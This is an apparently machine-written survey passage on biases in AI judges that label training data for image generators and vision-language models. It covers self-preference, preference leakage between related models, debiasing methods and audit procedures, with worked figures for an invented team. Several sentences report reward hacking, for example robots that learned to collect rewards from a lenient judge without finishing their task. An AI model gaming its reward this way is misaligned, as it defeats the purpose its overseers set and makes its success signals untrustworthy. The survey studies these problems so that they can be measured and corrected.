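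The small model, Mistral-7B, chose the better answer 32.2% of the time before training. Training on GPT-4's labels and explanations reduced this to 18.2%, while training on GPT-3.5's reduced it to 26.9%. Scores are below 50% partly because the test includes only difficult pairs, so the gap between the two teachers is better evidence of inheritance. The gap remained when the training data included only pairs on which both teachers had chosen the same answer (18.0% with GPT-4, 23.0% with GPT-3.5). The labels were then identical, so the written explanations must have carried part of the bias.

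The correction uses a second model, the assistant, that does not share the teacher's preference for its own answers:

1. The assistant labels the same pairs as the teacher. Pairs on which they agree train an auxiliary model with DPO.
2. The auxiliary model estimates how much better the preferred answer in each pair is. The pair stays in the dataset only if this margin is large enough.
3. The assistant lists the serious flaws in both answers and rewrites the teacher's explanation around them.
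4. The small judge trains on the remaining labels and the new explanations.

This method uses about 3,400 pairs and no new human labels. With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, the score on the bias test rose from 18.2% to 39.1%, and accuracy on MT-Bench, a set of human judgements, rose from 70.0% to 71.5%. Filtering the labels alone gave 27.4% on the bias test, and rewriting the explanations alone gave 33.5%. The bias-test score is sensitive to the margin threshold, falling to 23.9% with a stricter threshold and 27.7% with a looser one.

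Simply replacing GPT-4 with Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher worked almost as well against the bias as the full correction. The small judge scored 36.0% with the new teacher and 37.3% with the full correction, which used Qwen as the assistant. The full correction's main advantage was higher accuracy on most of the ordinary tests. Neither approach removes a bias that the teacher and the assistant share, because the filter uses their agreement as a sign of quality.

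### Judges that learn from their own planted errors

A VLM judge can also produce its own training pairs. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, started with Llama-3.2-11B and 100,000 prompts with images. For open questions, the model described an image and then inserted errors into a description while keeping its style, structure and length. For short-answer questions, the model answered each question 16 times. If the most common answer appeared at least five times, it became the preferred answer, and a different answer became the rejected one.

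The model then judged each pair in both orders and explained its choices. The researchers kept an explanation only if the model had chosen the intended answer both times, and they trained the model on what remained. They repeated the process four times. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks and some of their parts. Hallucination means statements that the image does not support.

| Test | Before | After four rounds |
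|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, overall | 38.3% | 53.8% |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 30.4% | 51.4% |
| Multimodal RewardBench, overall | 49.9% | 53.9% |
| Multimodal RewardBench, safety | 31.7% | 32.9% |
| Multimodal RewardBench, correctness of NoCaps captions | 58% | 52% |

The planted errors did not include harmful content, which probably explains the flat safety score. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline on NoCaps to its images, which are more varied than those in the training set. The judge had adapted to one range of images and got worse outside it. A team that wants to judge answers about its users' photographs should therefore build the judge's training set from such photographs, which need questions but no labels.

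The method can reinforce errors that the model makes consistently. Vo and colleagues found that VLMs usually count four legs in an image of a five-legged dog. If most of the 16 answers are "four", that becomes the preferred answer, and the judge learns to reject the correct one. The filter has a similar weakness, because it discards every pair that the judge gets wrong, and the judge most needs to learn from those pairs.

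### Tuning the judge's prompt from demonstrations

When a team has only a few labelled examples, it can search for a better prompt instead of changing the judge's weights. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to robots, using Qwen3-VL-8B to judge from video whether a robot has completed its task. With a generic instruction, the judge often marked the task as complete too early, for example when the robot had picked up a can but not yet put it down. Robots trained on these judgements learned to collect rewards without finishing the task.

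The method, Demo2Reward, needs between three and ten demonstrations in which a person has marked the moment of success. It cuts each one into many shorter clips, most of which end before the task is complete. A second VLM sees a demonstration, the current instruction and some of the judge's errors, and proposes a new instruction. The new version replaces the old one if it raises this score:

score = share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted

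In a can-moving task, the best instruction reduced false successes from 26.1% to 0%, but it also reduced the share of real successes the judge recognised from 100% to 68.8%. The score rose from 0.749 to 1.007. A judge that rejected everything would score 1.000, so recognising real successes adds almost nothing to the score. The researchers chose this weighting because a robot can exploit false successes, and they ran the search ten times to avoid instructions that make the judge reject everything.

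In simulation, training with the new prompts raised robots' success rates by up to 40%. On a real robot that put a lid on a pot, the success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the generic prompt and similar to that of a robot trained on a hand-written success test.

A judge that compares two images needs a different score, since favouring one kind of error would create a new bias. The prompt search can also overfit. The error rates for the can task come from the same demonstrations used to select the prompt, and Gumbsch and colleagues warn that a change in visual conditions could make a tuned prompt unreliable. One of their prompts described a blue stick as red because that wording happened to work better with the judge. The team has another reason for caution with saturation, because in tests by Hwang and colleagues, telling a judge to disregard superficial changes did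 little to reduce its preference for brighter images.

### Moving an image generator towards photographs

Adapting the judge does nothing for a generator that has never seen natural skin. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, addressed this by using real photographs as the preferred images, with no human or VLM labels. They built their pairs from 25,096 professional photographs in HPDv3:

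1. They kept the 10,475 photographs with above-average colourfulness.
2. A saliency model found the most eye-catching part of each photograph, and an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, repainted that part from the caption.
3. They dropped pairs in which PickScore rated the two versions almost equally, which left 4,041.
4. They kept the 512 pairs whose original photographs had the highest PickScore.

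The whole process took about 52 hours on one graphics card.

Training has two stages. The first pairs a noised photograph with an image that the current model has partly generated from the same caption. The training target is the added noise for the photograph and the current model's own noise prediction for the generated image. As in diffusion DPO, a frozen copy of the starting model provides the baseline. The loss falls when the model in training improves on the frozen copy's noise estimate by more for the photograph than for the generated image. Once the difference between the two improvements reaches a small margin, the pair stops affecting the model. This stage moves the generator towards the photographs as a group.

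Stage two is ordinary diffusion DPO. The photograph is the preferred image, the partly repainted copy is the rejected one, and the model from stage one becomes the new frozen reference. The two images in each pair have the same layout and background, so the comparison concentrates on the repainted part.

The table compares the results with DPO on the human-labelled pairs of Pick-a-Pic v2. HPSv3 predicts human preference, and DeQA rates image quality.

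| Generator | Training pairs | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 20.65 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 851,000 human-labelled | 21.03 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 512 from photographs | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 22.42 | 10.03 | 4.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 851,000 human-labelled | 22.70 | 10.79 | 3.96 |
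| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 512 from photographs | 22.80 | 12.77 | 4.26 |

Eighteen people also compared images from the newer generator. On 22 of 30 prompts for anime and concept art, which are not meant to look like photographs, most of them preferred the photograph-trained model to the starting model. Most preferred it to the model trained on human labels on 19 of 30 prompts, but chance alone would produce a result at least that high about 10% of the time.

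Chen and colleagues then varied one part of the method at a time, using Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Version | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Stage one only | 20.87 | 6.83 | 3.75 |
| Stage two only | 20.74 | 6.11 | 3.93 |
| No selection of photographs or pairs | 20.88 | 6.91 | 3.94 |
| Top 512 by PickScore, no other filters | 21.05 | 7.25 | 3.96 |
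| Rejected image generated from scratch | 21.05 | 7.09 | 4.00 |
| Popular generated images instead of photographs | 21.57 | 8.67 | 4.01 |

Stage one contributed most to the preference scores, and stage two contributed most to image quality. Increasing the number of pairs from 256 to 512 helped, but larger sets added little. Repainting with two newer generators gave similar scores, so the method does not depend on a particular repainting model.

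In the last row, popular AI-generated images from the website Civitai gave higher scores than real photographs on all three measures, which complicates the case for using photographs. Either the two-stage training matters more than the photographs, or the scorers are biased towards the look of generated images. If the scorers are biased, their scores don't reliably show whether a generator has become more realistic. PickScore also selected the training pairs, so a higher PickScore after training is weak evidence of improvement. HPSv3 has a similar problem because it comes from the same project as HPDv3, the source of the photographs.

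Although no judge labels the pairs, the selection steps still introduce preferences. The colourfulness filter would be a poor choice for the invented team because it presents strong colours as the ideal. Adding it to the PickScore selection also slightly lowered the scores, with PickScore going from 21.05 to 21.02 and HPSv3 from 7.25 to 7.19. The team can leave it out and check the saturation of the photographs that PickScore selects.

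Professional photographs also reflect one idea of a good picture, with careful lighting and composition. A team whose users want ordinary phone pictures should collect those instead. Because the photograph wins every pair, training can also encourage the real-versus-generated shortcut. The generator may learn to avoid traces of Stable Diffusion 1.5's repainting while keeping its own faults that don't appear in the repainted copies.

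### Why pairs should come from the model in training

Stage two worked much better after stage one. Research on VLMs suggests that this is because DPO has trouble teaching a model to produce something it would almost never produce already. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) calls an answer on-policy if the starting model gives it more than a negligible probability, and off-policy otherwise.

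Under the ideal formula with β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an answer whose reward is one unit higher than the alternatives by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. This raises an answer with a starting probability of 1% to 99.6%, but an answer that starts at one in a trillion reaches only about one in 45 million, so users will almost never see it.

DPO's updates also fade too early. Each pair has a weight that starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. If training makes the one-in-a-trillion answer a million times as probable, the pair's weight falls to 0.2 at β = 0.1, although the model would still give that answer only once in a million attempts. *P²-DPO* (2026) uses the same argument to support generating pairs from the model itself.

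Common ways of building preference pairs for a vision-language model (VLM) have different weaknesses. If another model inserts errors into a correct answer, the VLM learns to avoid mistakes it may never have made. If an expert rewrites the VLM's answer, the VLM may find the new version too improbable to learn from. If the VLM writes both answers, it can learn from them, but both may contain the same error.

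Yang and colleagues combined expert corrections with on-policy training in a method called OPA-DPO. The VLM answers questions about 4,800 images, and GPT-4V corrects the wrong sentences with as few changes as possible. A short round of supervised training on the corrected answers and on reference answers then makes both more probable, and DPO starts from this updated model. As in stage one of the photograph method, the purpose is to make the model likely to produce the preferred outputs before DPO compares them with others.

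LLaVA-1.5-7B initially hallucinated in 34.7% of its image descriptions. This fell to 22.6% with DPO alone, 23.2% with the supervised round alone and 11.6% with both. The descriptions also covered fewer of the objects in the images, 47.9% compared with 51.6% before. Another drawback is that the supervised round trains the VLM to imitate GPT-4V directly, including any mistakes in its corrections.

Later work mostly supports on-policy pairs. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) kept the VLM's own bad answers as the rejected answers and varied only the source of the preferred ones. After training, 13.7% of the VLM's responses on one benchmark mentioned absent objects when the preferred answers came from the VLM itself, compared with 24.3% when they came from the dataset's reference answers.

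They also dealt with errors that both answers share. They used a classifier, trained on 8,400 responses that another model had labelled, to check five answers to each question. They then dropped every question whose answers were all good or all bad. Without this step, the 13.7% rose to 19.0%, even though the dataset was nearly twice as large. The classifier is also a judge, so it needs the same bias tests as any other judge.

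Other methods get usable pairs in different ways:

- *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (2025) gives the VLM hints so that it can write a better answer itself.
- *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) has an object detector label the VLM's own answers, which avoids a VLM judge but leaves any errors the detector makes.
- *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a cheaper compromise, in which a team generates one batch of on-policy pairs before training and mixes it with existing data. This avoids calling the judge throughout training.

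However, on-policy data is not always better. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models on either the models' own answers or answers from an existing dataset, and used the same reward model to label both. The table shows the change in win rate, in percentage points, after one round.

| Model | Own answers | Dataset answers |
|---|---|---|
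| Llama-3-8B | +9.5 | +3.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | +5.6 | +12.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, after a round on dataset answers | +12.5 | +3.0 |
| Phi-2 | −1.6 | +0.2 |

Zephyr gained more from outside answers at first and from its own afterwards. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied examples early in training and high-quality ones later. The same order makes sense for the invented team, whose generator gives 99% of its portraits waxy skin. The generator produces too few portraits with natural skin to make on-policy pairs, so the team should start with photographs and switch to the generator's own images once natural skin is common in them.

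### Choosing a method

If neither the judge nor the model fits the target domain, a team should usually adapt the model first, because adaptation will change the model's outputs and a judge that was unbiased on the old images may be biased on the new ones. The team should then test the judge on the new outputs, using a human reference sample that was not used in the adaptation. The table gives the amounts of data the studies used, but another domain may need more or less.

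| Mismatch | Method | Data from the target domain | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge overvalues a known feature | Counterexamples | About 8,500 pairs, added to a larger preference dataset | Unknown biases, and possibly a reversed one |
| A small judge has copied its teacher's preferences | A different teacher, or a second model to filter labels and rewrite explanations | About 3,400 pairs, no new human labels | Biases that both models share |
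| The judge misses errors in answers about new kinds of image | Training on its own planted errors | 100,000 images with questions, no labels | Errors that the judge makes consistently |
| The judge misreads one clearly defined task | Prompt tuning | 3 to 10 labelled demonstrations | Missed successes, and overfitting to the demonstrations |
| The generator's images don't look like photographs | Two-stage training on photographs | 512 pairs, selected from about 25,000 photographs | The taste behind the selection, and faults that repainting does not show |
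| A VLM rarely gives the preferred answers | A short supervised round, then DPO | 4,800 images with questions and corrected answers | The corrector's mistakes, and less complete descriptions |
| A VLM sometimes gives good answers, but not reliably | On-policy pairs | About 6,400 questions with images and reference answers | Errors in every sampled answer, and the labeller's biases |

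## Auditing the fine-tuned model

A team that has corrected its labels and adapted its data still has to check what the trained model learned. The judge that labelled the data can't be used for this check, because its score rises whether the model has improved or has only learned the judge's biases.

Shapira and colleagues' covariance theorem shows why. If the measured feature g is the reward r itself, the change in its average is Cov_start(r, exp(r/β)) divided by a positive number. Since exp(r/β) rises with r, this covariance is never negative, so ideal training never lowers the average reward, whatever the reward measures.

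At β = 0.1, training on labels from the judge with the stronger lean raises the share of saturated images from 30% to 96%. If the images differ in nothing else that matters to users, the judge prefers the trained model's image to the starting model's 57% of the time (0.5 + 0.1 × 0.66), while users would prefer it 50% of the time. A team that saw only the judge's 57% would conclude that training had worked.

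A second automatic score helps only if it rewards something different from the score used in training. When Liu and colleagues trained an image generator on their own reward model, PickScore at first rose too, so it gave no early warning. Hong and colleagues sort automatic scores into two groups. PickScore, HPS, Aesthetic Score and DeQA measure appeal or quality, while object detectors and VQAScore check whether the image matches the prompt. A team that trains on scores from one group should test on scores from both.

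Separate scores also show trade-offs that a single score hides. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) gives an example of an image optimised for HPSv3 that earned a high reward but did not meet the prompt's requirements. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports that training on PickScore tended to reduce image quality, while training on a reward for legible text slightly reduced visual appeal.

### Preference leakage

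Switching to a new judge may not help if the new judge is related to a model that shaped the training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, which appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, measured this for language models trained on text that another language model had written. They distinguish three kinds of relatedness between the model that writes the data and the judge that scores the result:

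- **Same model:** one model does both jobs.
- **Inheritance:** one model comes from fine-tuning the other, or learned from its outputs.
- **Same family:** both belong to one line of models, such as two versions of GPT.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of two student models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They used versions of the students that had not been instruction-tuned, because that tuning might already have trained them to imitate another model. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then compared the students' answers on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 difficult questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions).

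Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. The preference leakage score for models i and j is:

PLS(i, j) = ½ × [ (WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i) ]

AVG(i, j) = ½ × [ WR(i, i) + WR(i, j) ]

On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the two judges' average of 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2%, 16.9% above the two judges' average of 54.05% for that student. The leakage score is the mean of these two excesses, 18.4%. When the students are about equally good and there are no ties, the score is close to the gap in percentage points between the judges' win rates for the same student, here 18.3.

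| Student | Data writers and judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 37.1% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Llama | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Llama and Gemini | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |

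The score measures disagreement between two judges, so it can't show which one is wrong. A score near zero, as for GPT-4o and Llama, could mean that both are unbiased or that they share a bias. The researchers therefore had three people compare answers to 100 of the questions. Measured against these human choices, Gemini favoured its own students the most and Llama favoured its own the least.

Closer relationships generally produced more leakage. The table shows average scores for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, or of models descended from them.

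| Relationship between data writer and judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage also rose steadily with the share of synthetic text in the training data, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared. Smaller student models often showed more leakage, perhaps because they learn mainly surface features.

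Those features help explain why leakage is hard to detect. Judges asked to recognise their own students' answers did no better than guessing. A small classifier trained to identify which of the three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time, so the students did carry traces of their teachers. When another model rewrote the answers to change their style but not their meaning, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Outsiders often can't check whether a judge and a student are related, because most developers don't disclose their training data.

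Warning GPT-4 against self-preference did not reduce its bias towards related models. On pairs with human labels, its net tendency to err in favour of those models was 17.8 points with the ordinary prompt and 18.3 with the warning. A correction estimated from similar, separately labelled examples reduced it to 7.3 points.

### How far this carries over to images

*Preference Leakage* concerns text models, and in its main experiments the related model wrote the training data. In an image pipeline, the VLM judge usually only chooses between outputs. In an experiment closer to that case, the researchers first trained Mistral on human-written text. GPT-4o and Gemini then each chose between two answers to each prompt, and the researchers used DPO to train one copy of Mistral on each set of choices. The average leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the students imitated the models' answers.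 The 5.2% figure is uncertain because rewording the judges' prompts in the main experiment moved individual scores by 2 to 10 points.

VLMs also favour their own writing about images. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 VLMs caption 4,500 photographs and score all 54,000 captions. After adjusting for how generous each judge was and how well each writer's captions scored overall, they found that all 12 models rated their own captions higher than the other judges did. Some also favoured captions from related models. This bias matters for VLM training because the candidates being judged are written answers. Neither study tests whether a judge favours images from a generator trained on that judge's labels or on those of a related judge.

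Relatedness matters less when the judge has a clear standard to apply. *Preference Leakage* found the least leakage on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), three judges from different companies graded five models using the same criteria and reference answers. They ranked the models identically and showed no detectable preference for their own companies' models. Choosing which of two images looks better depends much more on the judge's taste.

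### Choosing a second judge

The simplest precaution is to exclude related models as judges. *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking language models, drops any judge made by the same company as the model under test. The invented team should also exclude models related to its labelling judge or to any model that wrote training data or explanations.

Excluding judges from the first judge's model family doesn't remove preferences that different families share, such as a preference for brighter images. A second judge therefore needs the same saturation test as the first, and its ratings need to be compared with human ratings.

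*Who Judges Matters* (2026) separates favouritism from quality by keeping the candidate fixed and checking whether a related judge supports it more than unrelated judges do. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others mostly reflects which models are better. In the paper's data, that measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the models' ability. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) adds human labels. It measures how much more the judge prefers the candidate than people do, then subtracts the same excess for a group of control judges.

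Suppose people prefer the team's trained model to its starting model 52% of the time, unrelated AI judges prefer it 57% of the time, and a judge from the same model family as the labelling judge prefers it 64% of the time. The related judge is 12 points above the human rate and the unrelated judges are 5 points above it, which leaves 7 points of bias specific to the family. If everyone compares the same pairs, that 7-point difference doesn't depend on the human rate, so the team should also report the 5 points separately, because they could reflect a bias that all the judges share.

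Even slight favouritism by a judge can change a close ranking. In *VoxMem* (2026), a benchmark of memory in audio models, a Gemini judge and a GPT judge agreed on 97.95% of answers, but the Gemini judge favoured Gemini models by 0.88 points relative to the GPT judge. That is about the same as the gap between the first- and third-ranked models.

### A case where people confirmed the gain

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used separate judges for training and testing in *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations*, and had people check the results. They trained language models to write code that animates a physical scene, such as a ball rolling off a ramp. Each scene came with 4 to 12 yes-or-no questions about what the video should show, and the model earned a reward only if the code ran and every answer was yes. Three VLMs voted on the answers during training,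 and a fourth, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored the test scenes. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, the smaller of the two they trained.

| Stage | Passed by the test judge | Passed by people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| After supervised training | 4.4% | 6.1% | 88.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.1% | 15.8% | 88.7% |

The agreement rates are weaker evidence than they look. The 100% means little, because the untrained model produced almost no playable videos. The 88.2% can't cover the same videos as the pass rates beside it, because if the judge passed 4.4% and people passed 6.1%, they could disagree on at most 10.5%, not the 11.8% implied by the agreement rate. It may cover only some of the videos.

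The pass rates are more persuasive. If the model had learned to exploit the judges' weaknesses, its pass rate should have risen more with the test judge than with people. Instead, reinforcement learning raised it by 6.7 points with the test judge and 9.7 points with people.

The training and test judges were not fully separate. The test judge and one of the training judges both belong to the Qwen family, and the evaluation pipeline also selected the examples for supervised training. Most of the evidence that the improvement was real therefore comes from the human ratings. The judges also answered questions about specific events in the video, which left less room for their own preferences than a request for an overall preference would.

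### An audit procedure

The invented team can audit its own generator in six steps:

1. Write new prompts and run them through the starting model and the trained model with the same random seeds and settings.
2. Measure every feature that the judge tests flagged, using a tool that does not involve the judge. For saturation, the team can calculate it from the pixels.
3. Have people from the target audience and a judge from another family compare the outputs in random order. The raters should not know which model made which image, and they should not be the people who supplied the training labels.
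4. Train control models on human labels and on shuffled or reversed labels.
5. Test a VLM on real photographs, or compare a generator's images with photographs from the target domain.
6. Repeat the measurements on checkpoints saved during training.

Suppose the team generates 400 images with each model and finds that the saturated share has risen from 30% to 39%. Treating the two sets as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is:

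√(0.30 × 0.70 / 400 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 400) ≈ 0.033

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so the rise is 9 ± 6.6 points, or about 2 to 16. This is good evidence of a rise, but it doesn't establish the size precisely. Under the ideal formula at β = 1, the interval is consistent with a judge that picks the saturated image 53% to 67% of the time.

Using the same prompts for both models can narrow the interval. If 60 prompts change from an unsaturated image to a saturated one and 24 change the other way, the rise is still 36 out of 400, or 9 points. The standard error is now √(84 − 36²/400)/400, about 0.022, and the interval shrinks to ±4.4 points.

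Detecting smaller shifts takes far more images. At β = 1, the weaker lean would raise the share from 30% to only 34%. With independent samples, the team would need about 3,600 images from each model to have a 98% chance of detecting that increase. Measuring saturation costs almost nothing, so the main expense is generating the images. Features that need human raters, such as waxy skin, cost much more to measure.

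The interval applies only to these two models and does not account for variation between training runs. To attribute a shift to the labels, the team needs several runs for each set of labels.

### What control runs add

A change after training may not come from the judge's preferences. Kim and Choi list other causes, including learning the required format and a drift towards typical outputs. In most of their experiments, two models trained by judges with different preferences changed in the same direction and differed only in how much. An auditor who compared either model only with the starting model would have attributed the whole change to the judge.

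The table shows how control runs separate the causes. It uses the stronger lean at β = 1, a starting share of 30% and users who are indifferent to saturation. In the last column, some other part of training multiplies the odds of a saturated image by 1.3, regardless of the labels.

| Labels used for training | Saturated share, judge's lean only | With another cause as well |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's | 39% | 46% |
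| People's | 30% | 36% |
| The judge's, shuffled | 30% | 36% |
| The judge's, reversed | 22% | 27% |

In the last column, the share rises by 16 points with the judge's labels. It would have risen by 6 points with shuffled labels, which carry no information about saturation, so the judge's bias accounts for the other 10. The run on human labels shows what the same training would have produced with the preferences the team wants.

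Reversing the labels doubles the contrast but also trains the model to prefer worse images, so any feature that accompanies poor quality may increase. Reversing only the labels of pairs that people consider evenly matched avoids most of this problem.

Magistrali and colleagues used this design for their judges that loved an animal, with a neutral judge's labels as the control. Their results for cats were +5.5 points with the original labels and −7.9 with the reversed ones. Half the difference, 6.7 points, is the effect that changes sign when the labels are reversed, and the average, −1.2 points, is the effect that stays the same.

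A control run can also show that the labels contributed very little. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained a small VLM with DPO on pairs of its own outputs, including captions. Before training, 44.6% of its captions mentioned an object that was not in the image. Training reduced this to 39.0% with pairs labelled by a reward model, 41.4% with pairs labelled by an automatic checker, and 41.2% with pairs labelled at random. Without the random-label run, the checker's labels would have appeared to work. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned the image generator Qwen-Image in seven ways. Every version trained on selected images scored within two points of its random control.

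### Testing on real images

A VLM trained on generated images may improve only on generated images. If its accuracy rises from 70% to 78% on those but stays at 70% on photographs, it has learned something specific to the generator. The two test sets should contain the same kinds of question about similar scenes, because otherwise a difference in difficulty could produce the same gap.

Photographs from the target domain provide a reference point for an image generator. If the share of generated images that count as saturated rises from 30% to 39%, the generator has moved away from the photographs if 30% of them are saturated, but closer to them if 45% are. Users may still want stronger colours than photographs have, so this comparison supplements the human ratings.

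Public benchmarks of real images can give misleading scores if the model was trained on those images. Li, Fan and colleagues compared training and test images by visual fingerprint and looked for identical prompts. They found that 326 of the 1,247 pairs in VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for VLM judges and reward models, overlap with RLAIF-V, a widely used preference dataset with AI labels. Reward models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored about 0.80 on the overlapping pairs, while models not trained on it scored between 0.60 and 0.64. On the remaining 921 pairs, the models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V no longer scored higher.

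The overlapping pairs make up 26% of the benchmark, so an advantage of 0.16 to 0.20 on them adds 0.04 to 0.05 to the overall score, which is enough to reverse a ranking. One model fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored 0.735 on the full benchmark, ahead of a simpler model trained on altered captions, which scored 0.709. On the clean pairs, the RLAIF-V model scored 0.727 and the simpler model 0.747, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

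The invented team should run the same check on its own test set, including near-duplicate images, and report results on the images that don't overlap with the training data. It should also check its judge's training data. If the team chose the judge for its benchmark score, overlap with the benchmark may have inflated that score.

### From symptom to source

The table links patterns in the audit to their most likely source. If the team fine-tunes the same model that generated the training images, only a training run with images from another source can separate the effect of the images from that of the model.

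| What the audit finds | Likely source | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A feature rises with the judge's labels, falls with reversed ones and stays level with human and shuffled ones | Judge | Correct the labels with a human sample, or retrain the judge |
| A feature rises with human labels too, but not with shuffled ones | A taste that people share, or something that accompanies it | None if users want it, otherwise clearer instructions or different annotators |
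| A new defect appears with every set of labels, but not when the training images come from another source | Generator | Replace, mix or filter the images |
| A VLM improves on generated images but not on photographs | Generator | Add photographs to the training data |
| A defect was already common before training and remains so | Starting model | Train on photographs, or on images from a generator without the defect |
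| A feature grows with each checkpoint or round while human ratings stall | Training strength, which amplifies a bias in the reward | Stop earlier, raise β or run fewer rounds, then correct the labels |
| The labelling judge and its relatives report a gain that people do not see | Judge | Ignore those scores and look for the feature that the judges reward |

Training strength and judge bias often appear together, and a second run at a different β helps separate them from other causes. Under the ideal formula, halving β doubles the shift that a judge's bias causes in a feature's log-odds. If the measured shift roughly doubles, a bias in the reward is a plausible cause. If the shift stays the same, the team should look at the images or the training procedure. Real training follows the formula only loosely, so this test can suggest a cause but can't prove it.

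Raising β or stopping early also weakens what the model learned from the judge's sound choices. If the bias comes from a reward model the team trains itself, the team can try to remove it there. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million human votes, with random changes to the images' brightness, contrast and saturation. These changes make colour a less reliable clue to which image won. They also hide colour differences that users care about, so the team should check that the new reward model's rankings still match people's on pairs where colour matters. The paper also adds a separate penalty, but only for kinds of reward hacking its researchers had already observed.

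After a repair, the team should repeat the audit on new prompts with new raters, because it chose the repair using the old results.
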